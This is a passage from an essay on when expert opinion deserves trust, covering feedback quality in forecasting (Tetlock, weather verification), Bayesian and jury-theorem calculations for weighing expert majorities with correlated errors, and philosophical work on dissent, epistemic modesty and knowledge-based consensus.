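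A field can have experts only if it has regularities to learn, and feedback lets you find out whether it does have experts. A field can have good feedback without any regularities. Waters and Gobet give the example of roulette in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*. A player learns exactly where the ball landed after every spin, but he can't learn to predict the next spin because no cue predicts it. The feedback is still useful to anyone deciding whether to trust him, because if you write down his predictions for a month, you will see that he has no skill.

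Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition is relevant even when experts support their views with arguments, as they usually do when they disagree. Somebody still has to judge whether a premise is plausible or an analogy is close enough, and those judgments often come to mind as suddenly as the nurses' did. Kornblith himself attributes progress in mathematics partly to mathematicians learning which intuitions to trust. Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to doubt Kelly's suggestion that people who reason well have some awareness of doing so. They find that correct intuitions don't feel different from incorrect ones, and that confidence often depends on how neatly the information fits together rather than on how good it is.

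### Learning in one setting and judging in another

People can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt and unequivocal feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms *kind learning environment*, for situations with accurate and plentiful feedback, and *wicked learning environment*, for situations where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by separating the setting in which you learn something from the target setting, in which you use it to make a prediction or a choice. An environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

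Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose new employees. In the kindest case, test scores predict performance perfectly, and new applicants are like the old ones. In a more realistic kind case, the scores predict performance only roughly, but she can still learn how much to rely on them.

Suppose she hires only people who score above 10, and 80% of them do well. This doesn't show that the test works. If 80% of the people she turned away would also have done well, the test is useless. She can't find out by hiring more people with high scores, because she never sees how the people she turns away would have done.

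The target setting can also be narrower than the learning setting. Suppose an employer has learned from a wide range of applicants, and then the local university lowers its standards and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool. If she doesn't notice, she will expect her next employees to be as good as the last ones.

In another kind of mismatch, the judgment itself changes the outcome. If the company gives everyone with a high score an excellent mentor, those people may do well because of the mentors, and the test will look better than it is. Hogarth gives the example of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

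Finally, the two settings may have nothing in common, as when the manager judges applicants by their looks and looks are unrelated to how well people do the job.

More data will reduce the effect of random error, but it often won't fix a systematic mismatch. A thousand more patients would only have made the typhoid doctor more confident. Kind environments aren't always easier, though. If the test scores were very noisy, the manager might predict worse than she would in some wicked environments, but she could at least find out how bad her predictions were.

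Hogarth and colleagues point out that people who predict beyond the range of past data also lack the cases they need. Long-range forecasters are usually in this position. An expert may have learned from hundreds of events that unfolded over a year or two, and then give an opinion about the next thirty years.

### Political experts and weather forecasters

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on a project that ran for almost twenty years. It collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). In the basic design, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated how likely each was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

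Tetlock then scored their *calibration* and *discrimination*. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. You need both, because someone who always gives the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one case from another.

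The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than if they had given each outcome a probability of one third. They beat a group of undergraduates, but according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, predicting that recent trends would continue worked better than asking the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did far better. Experts were no more accurate about their own specialty than about other subjects.

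Style of thinking did distinguish the better forecasters. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small ideas "foxes". When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% as much as they should have, given their earlier forecasts, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19% as much. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had, which makes it hard to learn from their mistakes.

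Weather forecasters do much better than political forecasters. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities of rain. According to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, it rained on 90% of the days when they put the chance of rain at 90%. Larrick and Feiler give two reasons for the difference. Weather is more predictable than politics, and weather forecasters get better feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day whether she was right, then makes another forecast. Political outcomes arrive later, their meaning is less clear, and each situation has few close precedents.

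Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, show what such feedback makes possible. They compared 169,163 forecasts from an American television network's website with rainfall at 42 locations. The error of a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If you say 0.9 and it rains, your error is 0.01. If it stays dry, your error is 0.81. Bickel and Kim then compared the forecasts with the simple policy of always giving the average frequency of rain:

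skill = 1 − (average error of the forecasts) / (average error of the simple policy)

For same-day forecasts, the error was 0.095, compared with 0.148 for the average, which gives a skill of about 36%. Skill fell to 24% two days ahead, 8% five days ahead and almost zero at seven days. At eight days it was −12%, so the average would have been more accurate than the forecast. Human forecasters rarely adjusted the computer's output more than six days ahead, so the later figures mostly measure the software's skill.

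The eight-day forecasts were bad even though anyone could check them eight days later. As with roulette, good feedback showed the limits of skill. It also exposed a bias in the better forecasts. When the website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect this bias came partly from the tools forecasters used to adjust the computer's figures. Feedback lets other people measure experts' mistakes, even if the experts don't correct them.

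Kahneman and Klein drew the stronger conclusion from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting must fail because history depends too much on chance. If the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have predicted how. They may be right about the distant future, but Tetlock's study doesn't establish it. The experts had little reason to do their best, because the study offered no prizes for accuracy and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part.

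### What forecasting tournaments changed

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a competition to see how well people could forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters couldn't do well by simply predicting that nothing would change.

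Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and they beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. The team had randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could measure what improved accuracy. Training people to avoid common biases improved it by about 10%, and working in groups or prediction markets helped by a similar amount. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added about 35%.

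Each year the team put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite groups. Some experts it consulted thought these people had just been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average, but they didn't. This is strong evidence that some people are better than others at forecasting politics up to a year ahead, and it took a scored competition to identify them.

The tournament therefore showed that the most pessimistic reading of Tetlock's earlier study was wrong. It also showed that people can improve the feedback in a field by asking precise questions with deadlines and recording the answers. But its questions were ones that would be resolved within about a year, so the results provide almost no evidence about long-range forecasts.

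The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can sometimes help even over 25 years, though the samples were small and the measures of expertise were crude.

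Their results also depended on events that could easily have turned out differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. When forecasts concern a few rare events, chance can make good judgment look bad, or the reverse.

There may be other ways to become an expert in a wicked environment. In The Brains Blog's *Expertise*, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson suggests that doctors in internal medicine can do it by slowing down, explaining their reasons and considering alternatives. He also recommends checking how common an outcome is before looking at the details of a case. This is plausible, and the tournament gives some support to the idea that training helps. But the organizers had to compare the forecasts with outcomes to tell that the training worked. Philosophers already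 explain their reasons and consider alternatives, but nobody can check their conclusions against outcomes in the same way.

### Outcomes, proofs and criticism

Experts can learn that they are wrong from events, from a formal check such as a proof, or from colleagues who criticize their reasoning. Events test a conclusion directly. If you ruled out rain and it rains, your forecast was wrong, however good your argument looked. But you might be right for bad reasons, so it takes many outcomes to separate skill from luck.

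A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. In mathematics that is usually the whole question. In economics, you may prove that a tax cut would raise output in your model, but you still need to know whether the economy is enough like the model, which no proof can show.

Formal checks can also catch mistakes in forecasts before anything has happened. Suppose you think the chance of nuclear war is the same each year, whatever happened in earlier years. If the yearly probability is *f*, the probability of at least one war in *T* years is

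1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If the chance of war is 1% every year (*f*), the chance of at least one war in 100 years (*T*) is 63.4%. Tetlock and Karvetski's group use this example to show how quickly risks add up. If you give a 1% chance of war this year and also a 1% chance of war this century, you have made a mistake, and I can point it out now. You could fix it by raising your estimate for the century to 63% or by lowering your estimate for the year to about 0.01%, but you can't tell from the mathematics which correction is right.

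Criticism by colleagues has the same limitation, and in philosophy it is often the only feedback available. Nearly all philosophers agree that these three claims can't all be true: (1) you know that you have hands; (2) if you know that, you can also know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, with a computer producing your experiences; (3) you can't know that you aren't such a brain. Skeptics reject the first claim, and their opponents reject one of the others. Each side can show the other what is implausible about its position, and careful criticism will remove bad arguments on both sides. But even after correcting every mistake that both recognize, they may still disagree about which claim is false. Critics can also refute an argument whose conclusion is true.

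Colleagues may also share a mistake. Larrick and Feiler note that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, although it harmed patients. They also observe that an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. Other astrologers could correct errors in his charts without improving his predictions.

Criticism is better evidence of who is right when something besides the critics' own opinions supports their standards. Firefighters judge each other partly by how far a fire spread and how much damage it did. A mathematician who criticizes a proof can point to the line that doesn't follow, and the proof's author will usually agree. Waters and Gobet use the term *respect experts* for people whose expertise only their peers have assessed. Such people may be very good, but their peers' respect is good evidence of that only if those peers are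 reliable judges.

### Five properties of robust feedback

*Robust feedback* is prompt, frequent, clear, independent of the opinions it tests and relevant to the question at issue. Promptness helps because people forget or misremember their predictions. It is probably the least important of the five for a field as a whole, since written records can make up for a delay.

The frequency of feedback matters because luck can hide skill for a long time. Suppose a forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. After *n* questions, the typical random variation in a guesser's score is about 0.5/√*n*. The forecaster's advantage of 0.1 is twice that size only when *n* reaches 100, which takes a little over three months at one question a day but a century at one a year. A field can shorten the wait by pooling many people's experience, which is how societies learned which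 mushrooms are poisonous.

Feedback is clear if people on both sides would agree about what it shows. Tetlock and Mellers's group point out that a forecaster who says something "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Forecasters who are wrong can also insist that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. These excuses are hard to rule out because they are sometimes true.

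The typhoid doctor's feedback was fairly prompt and clear, but it wasn't independent, because he caused the outcomes he predicted. Feedback also lacks independence when the people who judge an answer rely on the same assumptions as the people who gave it. Feedback is relevant if success on the questions it covers is good evidence of success on the question you care about. A forecaster's record of predicting rain one day ahead is highly relevant to her forecast for two days ahead, but much less relevant to her views on the climate in 2100.

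The ratings below are reasoned judgments, not measurements. They apply to the main kind of feedback that each field has.

| Field and main feedback | Prompt | Frequent | Clear | Independent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting, a few days ahead: observed weather | High | High | High | High | High |
| Mathematics: checking of proofs | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Macroeconomics: economic data | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
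| Philosophy: criticism by colleagues | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Long-range technology forecasting: outcomes of earlier forecasts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

Mathematics gets only a medium rating for promptness because experts can take years to check a long proof. Its rating for independence is more debatable, since the people who check proofs are also mathematicians. But the rules of proof leave them little room for opinion, and a computer can check a proof that is written out in full detail.

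Macroeconomists get new growth figures every quarter, but recessions are rare, and so many things change at once that it is hard to say what caused one. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If a central bank expects a recession and cuts interest rates, the recession may not come, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was reasonable. Feedback on forecasts of next quarter's growth would therefore deserve a higher rating than feedback on claims about what causes recessions. For the same reason, an auditor can be better at checking invoices than at detecting fraud.

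Philosophers get criticism quickly and often, which may be why their field can look healthier than it is. A philosopher who presents a paper can hear a dozen objections within the hour, but none of them tests the conclusion the way tomorrow's weather tests a forecast. Logic and other formal parts of philosophy would get ratings closer to those for mathematics.

Long-range technology forecasters could get clearer and more frequent feedback by copying the tournaments and asking precise questions about the next year or two, as some forecasters of AI progress have done. But these questions are less relevant to long-range forecasts. Predicting next year's computer prices is a different task from predicting what computers will do in thirty years, and it could take thirty years to find out how much skill at the first carries over to the second.

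## How much a majority of experts should count

Kornblith leaves open how far to trust a majority that is clear but not overwhelming, or any majority in a field with a middling record. Probability theory can answer this question if you can estimate how accurate the experts are and how independently they reached their opinions.

Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.5, and you then learn that seven of ten experts accept it and three reject it. Depending on what else you know about the experts, this split can make you almost certain of the claim or leave your credence at 0.5.

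### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result on this subject in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, a group chooses between two options by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, and the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

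If three experts are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one expert. With eleven such experts, it is right 92% of the time. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more experts lowers its accuracy further.

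### Weighing the votes

The theorem tells you how often majorities are right in general, but not how confident to be after seeing a particular split. For that you need Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a credence in response to evidence. An expert with accuracy *p* accepts a true claim with probability *p* and a false one with probability 1 − *p*. Each vote in favor therefore multiplies the odds on the claim by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. (The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.) In logarithms:

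new log odds = old log odds + (votes for − votes against) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In the example, the old odds are even, so their logarithm is 0, and the majority leads by four votes. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the new log odds are 4 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 3.39, or odds of 29.6 to 1, which is a credence of 0.97. If each is right 60% of the time, your credence should be 0.84, and at 55% it should be 0.69.

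Only the lead matters in this formula, so a 52 to 48 split counts for as much as a 7 to 3 split. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) give a more extreme example in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. If jurors are independent and 80% reliable, a unanimous vote by ten of them gives the same odds as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, about a million to one. Easwaran and colleagues note that many people would find the unanimous vote more convincing.

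Those people have a point, because in practice you don't know how reliable the jurors are. If 2,010 jurors really were 80% reliable, you would expect about 1,600 of them to agree, so a near tie is strong evidence that they aren't. Suppose you know only that the jurors are no worse than a coin toss, and you consider every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely. Your credence in the majority's verdict should then be 0.9995 after the unanimous vote, but only about 0.59 after the vote of 1,010 to 1,000.

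### When you know nothing about the experts' accuracy

Now suppose you have no idea how accurate the ten experts are, and consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the claim is true, seven experts were right and three were wrong. If it is false, three were right and seven were wrong. To find how probable these votes are in each case, you average over all the values of *p*:

if the claim is true: ∫₀¹ *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³ d*p* = 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1320

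if the claim is false: ∫₀¹ *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷ d*p* = 3! × 7!/11! = 1/1320

The votes are equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so your credence stays at 0.50, as it would even if all ten experts agreed. The experts may be 70% accurate and the claim true, but it is just as likely that they are 30% accurate and the claim false, and you would expect the same votes in both cases. Every possible accuracy *p* pairs with 1 − *p* in this way, so swapping the two in the integral for a true claim gives the integral for a false one.

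This supports Kornblith's view that expert opinion is worth little in a field without a record. But the result depends on allowing that experts might do worse than chance. If you consider only accuracies from 50% to 100%, the 7 to 3 split raises your credence to 0.89.

Trained people plausibly do at least as well as guessing on average across everything they study, but *p* is their accuracy on this kind of question, and a whole field can be wrong because its members share a false assumption. In the early twentieth century, for example, most geologists rejected continental drift. Ruling out every accuracy below 50% therefore seems too generous, though it is also harsh to consider 30% as likely as 70%. Without a track record, it is hard to say where between 0.50 and 0.89 your credence should be.

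### Adding a track record

Suppose the ten experts have made 20 earlier judgments between them on questions that now have clear answers, and 14 of those judgments were right. If you start with the same ignorance about *p*, you can add these results to the votes. If the claim is true, the experts have now been right 21 times and wrong 9 times. If it is false, they have been right 17 times and wrong 13 times. The odds on the claim are therefore

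∫₀¹ *p*²¹(1 − *p*)⁹ d*p* / ∫₀¹ *p*¹⁷(1 − *p*)¹³ d*p* = (21! × 9!)/(17! × 13!)

= (21 × 20 × 19 × 18)/(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) = 8.37

and your credence should be 8.37/9.37, or about 0.89. This is lower than the 0.97 you would have if you knew that each expert was 70% accurate, because 14 out of 20 might partly be luck. A record of 140 out of 200 would raise it to 0.96.

The record might also concern the wrong kind of question, as when financial analysts who are good at short-term judgments make long-term ones. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the experts' record bears on the present question, and that otherwise you know nothing about their accuracy. If the record does bear on it, the chance of seven votes for and three against is 22.0% if the claim is true and 2.6% if it is false. If the record doesn't bear on it, all eleven possible splits are equally likely, so the chance is 1/11, or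 9.1%, either way. Combining these gives:

if the claim is true: 0.3 × 0.220 + 0.7 × 0.091 = 0.130

if the claim is false: 0.3 × 0.026 + 0.7 × 0.091 = 0.072

Your credence should be 0.130/(0.130 + 0.072), or about 0.64. (You might expect 0.62, which is 30% of 0.89 plus 70% of 0.50. The answer is slightly higher because experts with this record would often split 7 to 3, so seeing that split makes it more likely that the record is relevant.)

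A longer record would hardly help. Even if you knew from thousands of past judgments that the experts were exactly 70% accurate, a 30% chance that their record was relevant to your question would keep your credence down to 0.68. In a field with a middling record, checking whether the experts succeeded at questions like yours is often more useful than counting more of their successes.

### Experts who make the same mistakes

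These calculations treat the experts' mistakes as independent, but experts usually work from much of the same evidence. Suppose that on 80% of questions the shared evidence points the right way, and each expert is right 80% of the time. On the other 20% it is misleading, and each is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, as before, but a majority of three is right 76% of the time rather than 78.4%. However many experts you add, the majority is never right much more than 80% of the time, because most of them are wrong together when the evidence is misleading.

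In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that assuming voters are competent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are independent. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions. But they accept the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, which they consider a better account of the wisdom of crowds.

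You can estimate how much information shared mistakes remove by using the correlation between experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the experts always go wrong together. If *n* experts each give a noisy estimate and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is about as accurate as the average of *k* independent experts, where

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2, *k* is 100/20.8, or about 5. A thousand experts would also count as about 5 independent ones, because *k* can never exceed 1/*r*. A correlation of 0.2 isn't especially high; it is about 0.19 in the example with misleading evidence. The formula is exact for averages of equally noisy estimates but only approximate for votes.

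With that correlation, the ten experts in the main example are worth about 3.6 independent ones. You can roughly allow for this by shrinking their four-vote lead in the same proportion, to about 1.4 votes. If each expert is 70% accurate, your credence should then be about 0.77 instead of 0.97. The correction is much bigger for larger groups. A 70 to 30 split among 100 independent experts with that accuracy would give odds of about 500 trillion to one, but with a correlation of 0.2, the odds are about 5 to 1.

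Common training is one reason experts make the same mistakes. If all seven supporters learned a faulty method from the same textbook, it may mislead all of them. Selection also matters. People may enter a field because they already find its assumptions plausible, and those who come to doubt them may leave. Suppose three more experts rejected the claim but have since left the field. If you counted them, the split would be 7 to 6, and at 70% accuracy your credence should be 0.70 rather than 0.97.

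Experts also copy each other. In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, which don't exist. If four of the seven supporters copied one of the other three, you have three independent opinions on each side, and your credence should stay at 0.50.

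*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) sets out the argument that you needn't suspend belief when one side is larger, because a majority can be more likely to be right than its individual members. That is true of independent voters who do better than chance. But philosophers teach each other, read the same papers and choose their own successors, so the size of a majority among them will exaggerate how much independent support a view has.

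### When agreement should make you more confident

Experts often report a credence instead of a vote. The average of their credences can never be higher than the most confident expert's credence, but sometimes it clearly should be. In a case that Easwaran and colleagues take from Christensen, a doctor has a credence of 0.97 that a dose is correct, after allowing for the chance that she made a mistake. An equally good colleague works it out separately and reports 0.96. Averaging would lower the doctor's credence to 0.965, even though her colleague agrees that the dose is correct.

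Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the experts' odds instead. If two experts have credences *p* and *q*, both should move to

*pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

For the doctors this gives 0.9987, which is reasonable because it is very unlikely that they both made the mistake. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. It also occurs with weaker opinions. Two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should become 69% sure. A friend who is 50% sure would make no difference.

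Multiplying the odds gives both people's opinions equal weight, so you can accept the equal weight view without averaging. Unlike averaging, it also gives the same result whichever peer you meet first. Suppose your credence is 0.3 and you meet two peers, one at 0.5 and one at 0.8. If you average each time, you end up at 0.6 if you meet the peer at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 if you meet the other first. If you multiply the odds, you end up at 0.63 in either order.

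Multiplying gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem if two conditions hold. The first is that the chance of an expert reporting a credence of *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. The second is that the experts' reports are independent once you know whether the claim is true. The voting formula is a special case, in which a vote in favor from an expert who is right 70% of the time counts as a credence of 0.7.

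*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use the same rule to resolve a dispute between experts. If one expert reports 0.9 and another 0.3, averaging gives 0.6, but multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.79. The more confident expert has more influence because her credence is further from 0.5, which suggests stronger evidence. This only makes sense if her confidence reflects her evidence, because otherwise an overconfident expert would have far too much influence.

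The experts also need to have different evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. They know only that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so each has a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, that Saturday will be sunny. Multiplying their odds gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or a credence of 0.98, although nobody has looked at a forecast. Dividing by 4 for each friend after the first counts the shared evidence only once and brings the credence back to 0.8.

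Counting the same evidence twice is harder to avoid once people have talked. Suppose two peers at 0.6 hear each other's opinions and both move to 0.69. If you start at 0.8 and multiply your odds by each of their new odds, you will reach 0.95 instead of the correct 0.9, because each peer's new credence already includes the other's evidence.

### How dissent can strengthen a consensus

If agreement can come from copying, complete agreement may be a bad sign. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that laypeople should often trust a theory more when a few experts reject it than when none do. His example is climate science, where one study found that 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position on human-caused global warming endorsed it. He thinks this is plausibly better evidence for a layperson than 100% agreement would have been.

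His explanation is that unanimity makes it more likely that groupthink has occurred, meaning that once a majority formed, virtually everyone else adopted its view without assessing the evidence. The additional agreement would then be no evidence about whether the theory was true. Experts who think for themselves sometimes make mistakes, so you would expect a few of them to reject even a true theory.

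Dellsén considers a case with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory. You think there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each remaining expert has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With the likelihoods he assumes for groupthink, a split of 95 to 5 supports the theory most strongly, and unanimity supports it only about as much as a split of 86 to 14.

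The effect can be even larger in a group of ten. Suppose each expert is 70% accurate, and there is a 5% chance that the last nine simply copied the first. If they all accept the claim, the odds are

(0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.7¹⁰)/(0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰) = 4.1

which gives a credence of 0.80. A 7 to 3 split gives 0.97, because it proves that they didn't all copy the first expert. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of dissent, since it ignores the possibility that only some of them copied. But it shows that a small suspicion of copying can remove most of the value of a unanimous vote.

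Dellsén doesn't claim that dissent always helps. If experts are almost certain to get a question right, as they are about whether the Earth is roughly spherical, you should expect unanimity. His argument also concerns small minorities and people who can't assess the evidence for themselves.

Disagreement about other questions can also make a consensus more credible. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, points out that a group willing to agree on a theory without good evidence will probably agree on much else too. If experts argue about much of their subject but agree on one theory, the evidence is more likely to justify that theory. Disagreement elsewhere supports the consensus if such disagreement is more probable when the consensus is justified than when it isn't.

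Experts sometimes play down their disagreements in public. In the 1950s, a panel of American geneticists reported on the dangers of atomic radiation but left out how much they disagreed about the uncertainties and the methods of calculation. According to a historical study that Dellsén cites, they apparently feared that the public would trust them less. If Dellsén is right, admitting those disagreements should have made their shared conclusions more credible.

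### Deferring to experts on almost everything

Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that on almost every question, your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and the people who know more than you. Your own view should count for no more than that of one other peer. Lewis imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge who is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but knows how good they are as judges, so his best estimate is 60%. If they disagreed about thousands of trees, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference each time than by favoring either of them.

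Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. If Adam gives his own reasons extra weight because he finds them convincing, he counts them twice, since his 80% is already based on them. Lewis admits that averaging isn't quite right in general. Suppose two coins have landed heads, and you have seen one while I have seen the other. We each report a credence of 0.5 that both are heads. We can then both be certain of it, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0. Averaging our credences or multiplying our odds would leave us at 0.5.

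Critics of modesty object that people hold opinions for many reasons besides careful study of the evidence, such as social pressure and a wish to agree with colleagues. Calculations strongly support this objection. Lewis notes that averaging 100 people's guesses makes the typical error about ten times smaller. That holds only if the guesses are independent. If the correlation between guesses is 0.2, the error becomes only 2.2 times smaller. Lewis accepts that dependence matters, and he gives little weight to most people's belief in God because they don't form it independently.

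But giving the majority's opinion less weight is not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose you are an eleventh judge. You start with a credence of 0.5, form your opinion independently and disagree with the seven experts. You should side with yourself only if your chance of being right is higher than the credence that their 7 to 3 majority would otherwise justify. If the two are equal, your judgment offsets theirs and your credence should remain 0.5.

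| What you know about the ten experts | Credence in the majority's view, and the reliability you need to offset it |
|---|---|
| Each is 70% accurate, with independent errors | 0.97 |
| Each is 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.2 (approximate) | 0.77 |
| They were right 14 times out of 20 on similar questions | 0.89 |
| The same record, with a 30% chance that it is relevant | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

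Another objection is that experts' opinions stop being evidence once you understand the question and why they answer it as they do. This would be correct if you knew that nothing that caused their opinions depended on the truth. But you could also be wrong that you understand them. Lewis describes a student who learns an argument in an introductory economics class that minimum wages must destroy jobs. Economists all know this argument, and many still support a minimum wage, so the student has probably missed something.

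Critics also say that you may know something the experts don't, an exception Kornblith allows too. The voting formula can't rule this out, because the experts voted without your evidence. Lewis recommends estimating what they would think if they saw it, and then showing it to them. This is good advice when the experts will consider it fairly, but a field that suffers from groupthink may reject good evidence.

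A personal record of successful dissent is a better reason to hold out. If you have also been right on 14 of 20 similar questions, your expected accuracy is (14 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 68%. That isn't enough to overrule the seven experts if their record is relevant, but it is just enough if their record has only a 30% chance of being relevant and yours certainly is. Lewis's impression is that people with a reputation as successful contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, though he has not counted their successes.

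The most serious difficulty for modesty is deciding which experts to follow. Lewis says that in the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted them. You can't choose between these groups without knowing something about the subject yourself. This objection looks strong because, in the calculations, doubt about whether the record was relevant reduced your credence from 0.89 to 0.64.

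When you know nothing about the experts' accuracy, you would only need to be more accurate than a coin toss to offset their majority. But like Fred, you may have no record showing that you are even that accurate. Lewis thinks that when experts can't settle a question and nobody can tell which of them is more reliable, you have little hope of doing better.

Deferring can also make a field's opinions less useful to everyone else. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and Charlie, who has looked at the tree himself, is 40% sure. Averaging the three original opinions would give Charlie 53%, but if Beatrice reports her new credence, he will get 60%, because Adam's opinion will have counted one and a half times. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that people who serve as experts should judge the evidence for themselves.

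Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. Beatrice should tell other people that her own reading of the evidence supports 40%, while privately believing 60%. Lewis thinks the economist Scott Sumner does something similar. Sumner argues for his own views on macroeconomics because he thinks that helps the profession find the truth, but he says that if he were dictator, he should adopt the policy most economists support.

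## How to recognise a field whose agreement is evidence of truth

A majority of experts deserves a lot of weight if the experts are accurate and mostly independent, but you can rarely measure their accuracy or independence. Nobody has scored geologists or virologists the way Tetlock scored political experts. You have to judge from other signs whether a field is *consensus-forming*, meaning that its disputes usually end in lasting agreement because of evidence or proof. Agreement alone isn't enough, because it can also come from fashion, as it does when tailors agree about lapels.

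### Explaining why experts agree

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), treats agreement as something that needs an explanation. If you hear squeaking in the kitchen, find chewed cheese and see a hole under the cupboard, you conclude that you have a mouse, because that best explains all of this. Similarly, you can conclude that experts know something if their knowledge best explains why they agree.

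Boaz Miller lists three rival explanations for expert agreement. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may have been unlucky, because misleading evidence or a shared bias keeps leading them to the same mistake. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In the 1950s, for example, some geneticists hid their disagreements about radiation, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety.

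Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

The experts must share standards, meaning that they use their main terms in the same sense and accept the same kinds of evidence. Miller calls this *social calibration*. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations conference on population succeeded, on one analysis, largely because countries could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own ways. Experts can share standards without agreeing about everything. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality, so Miller limits their consensus to the part they share.

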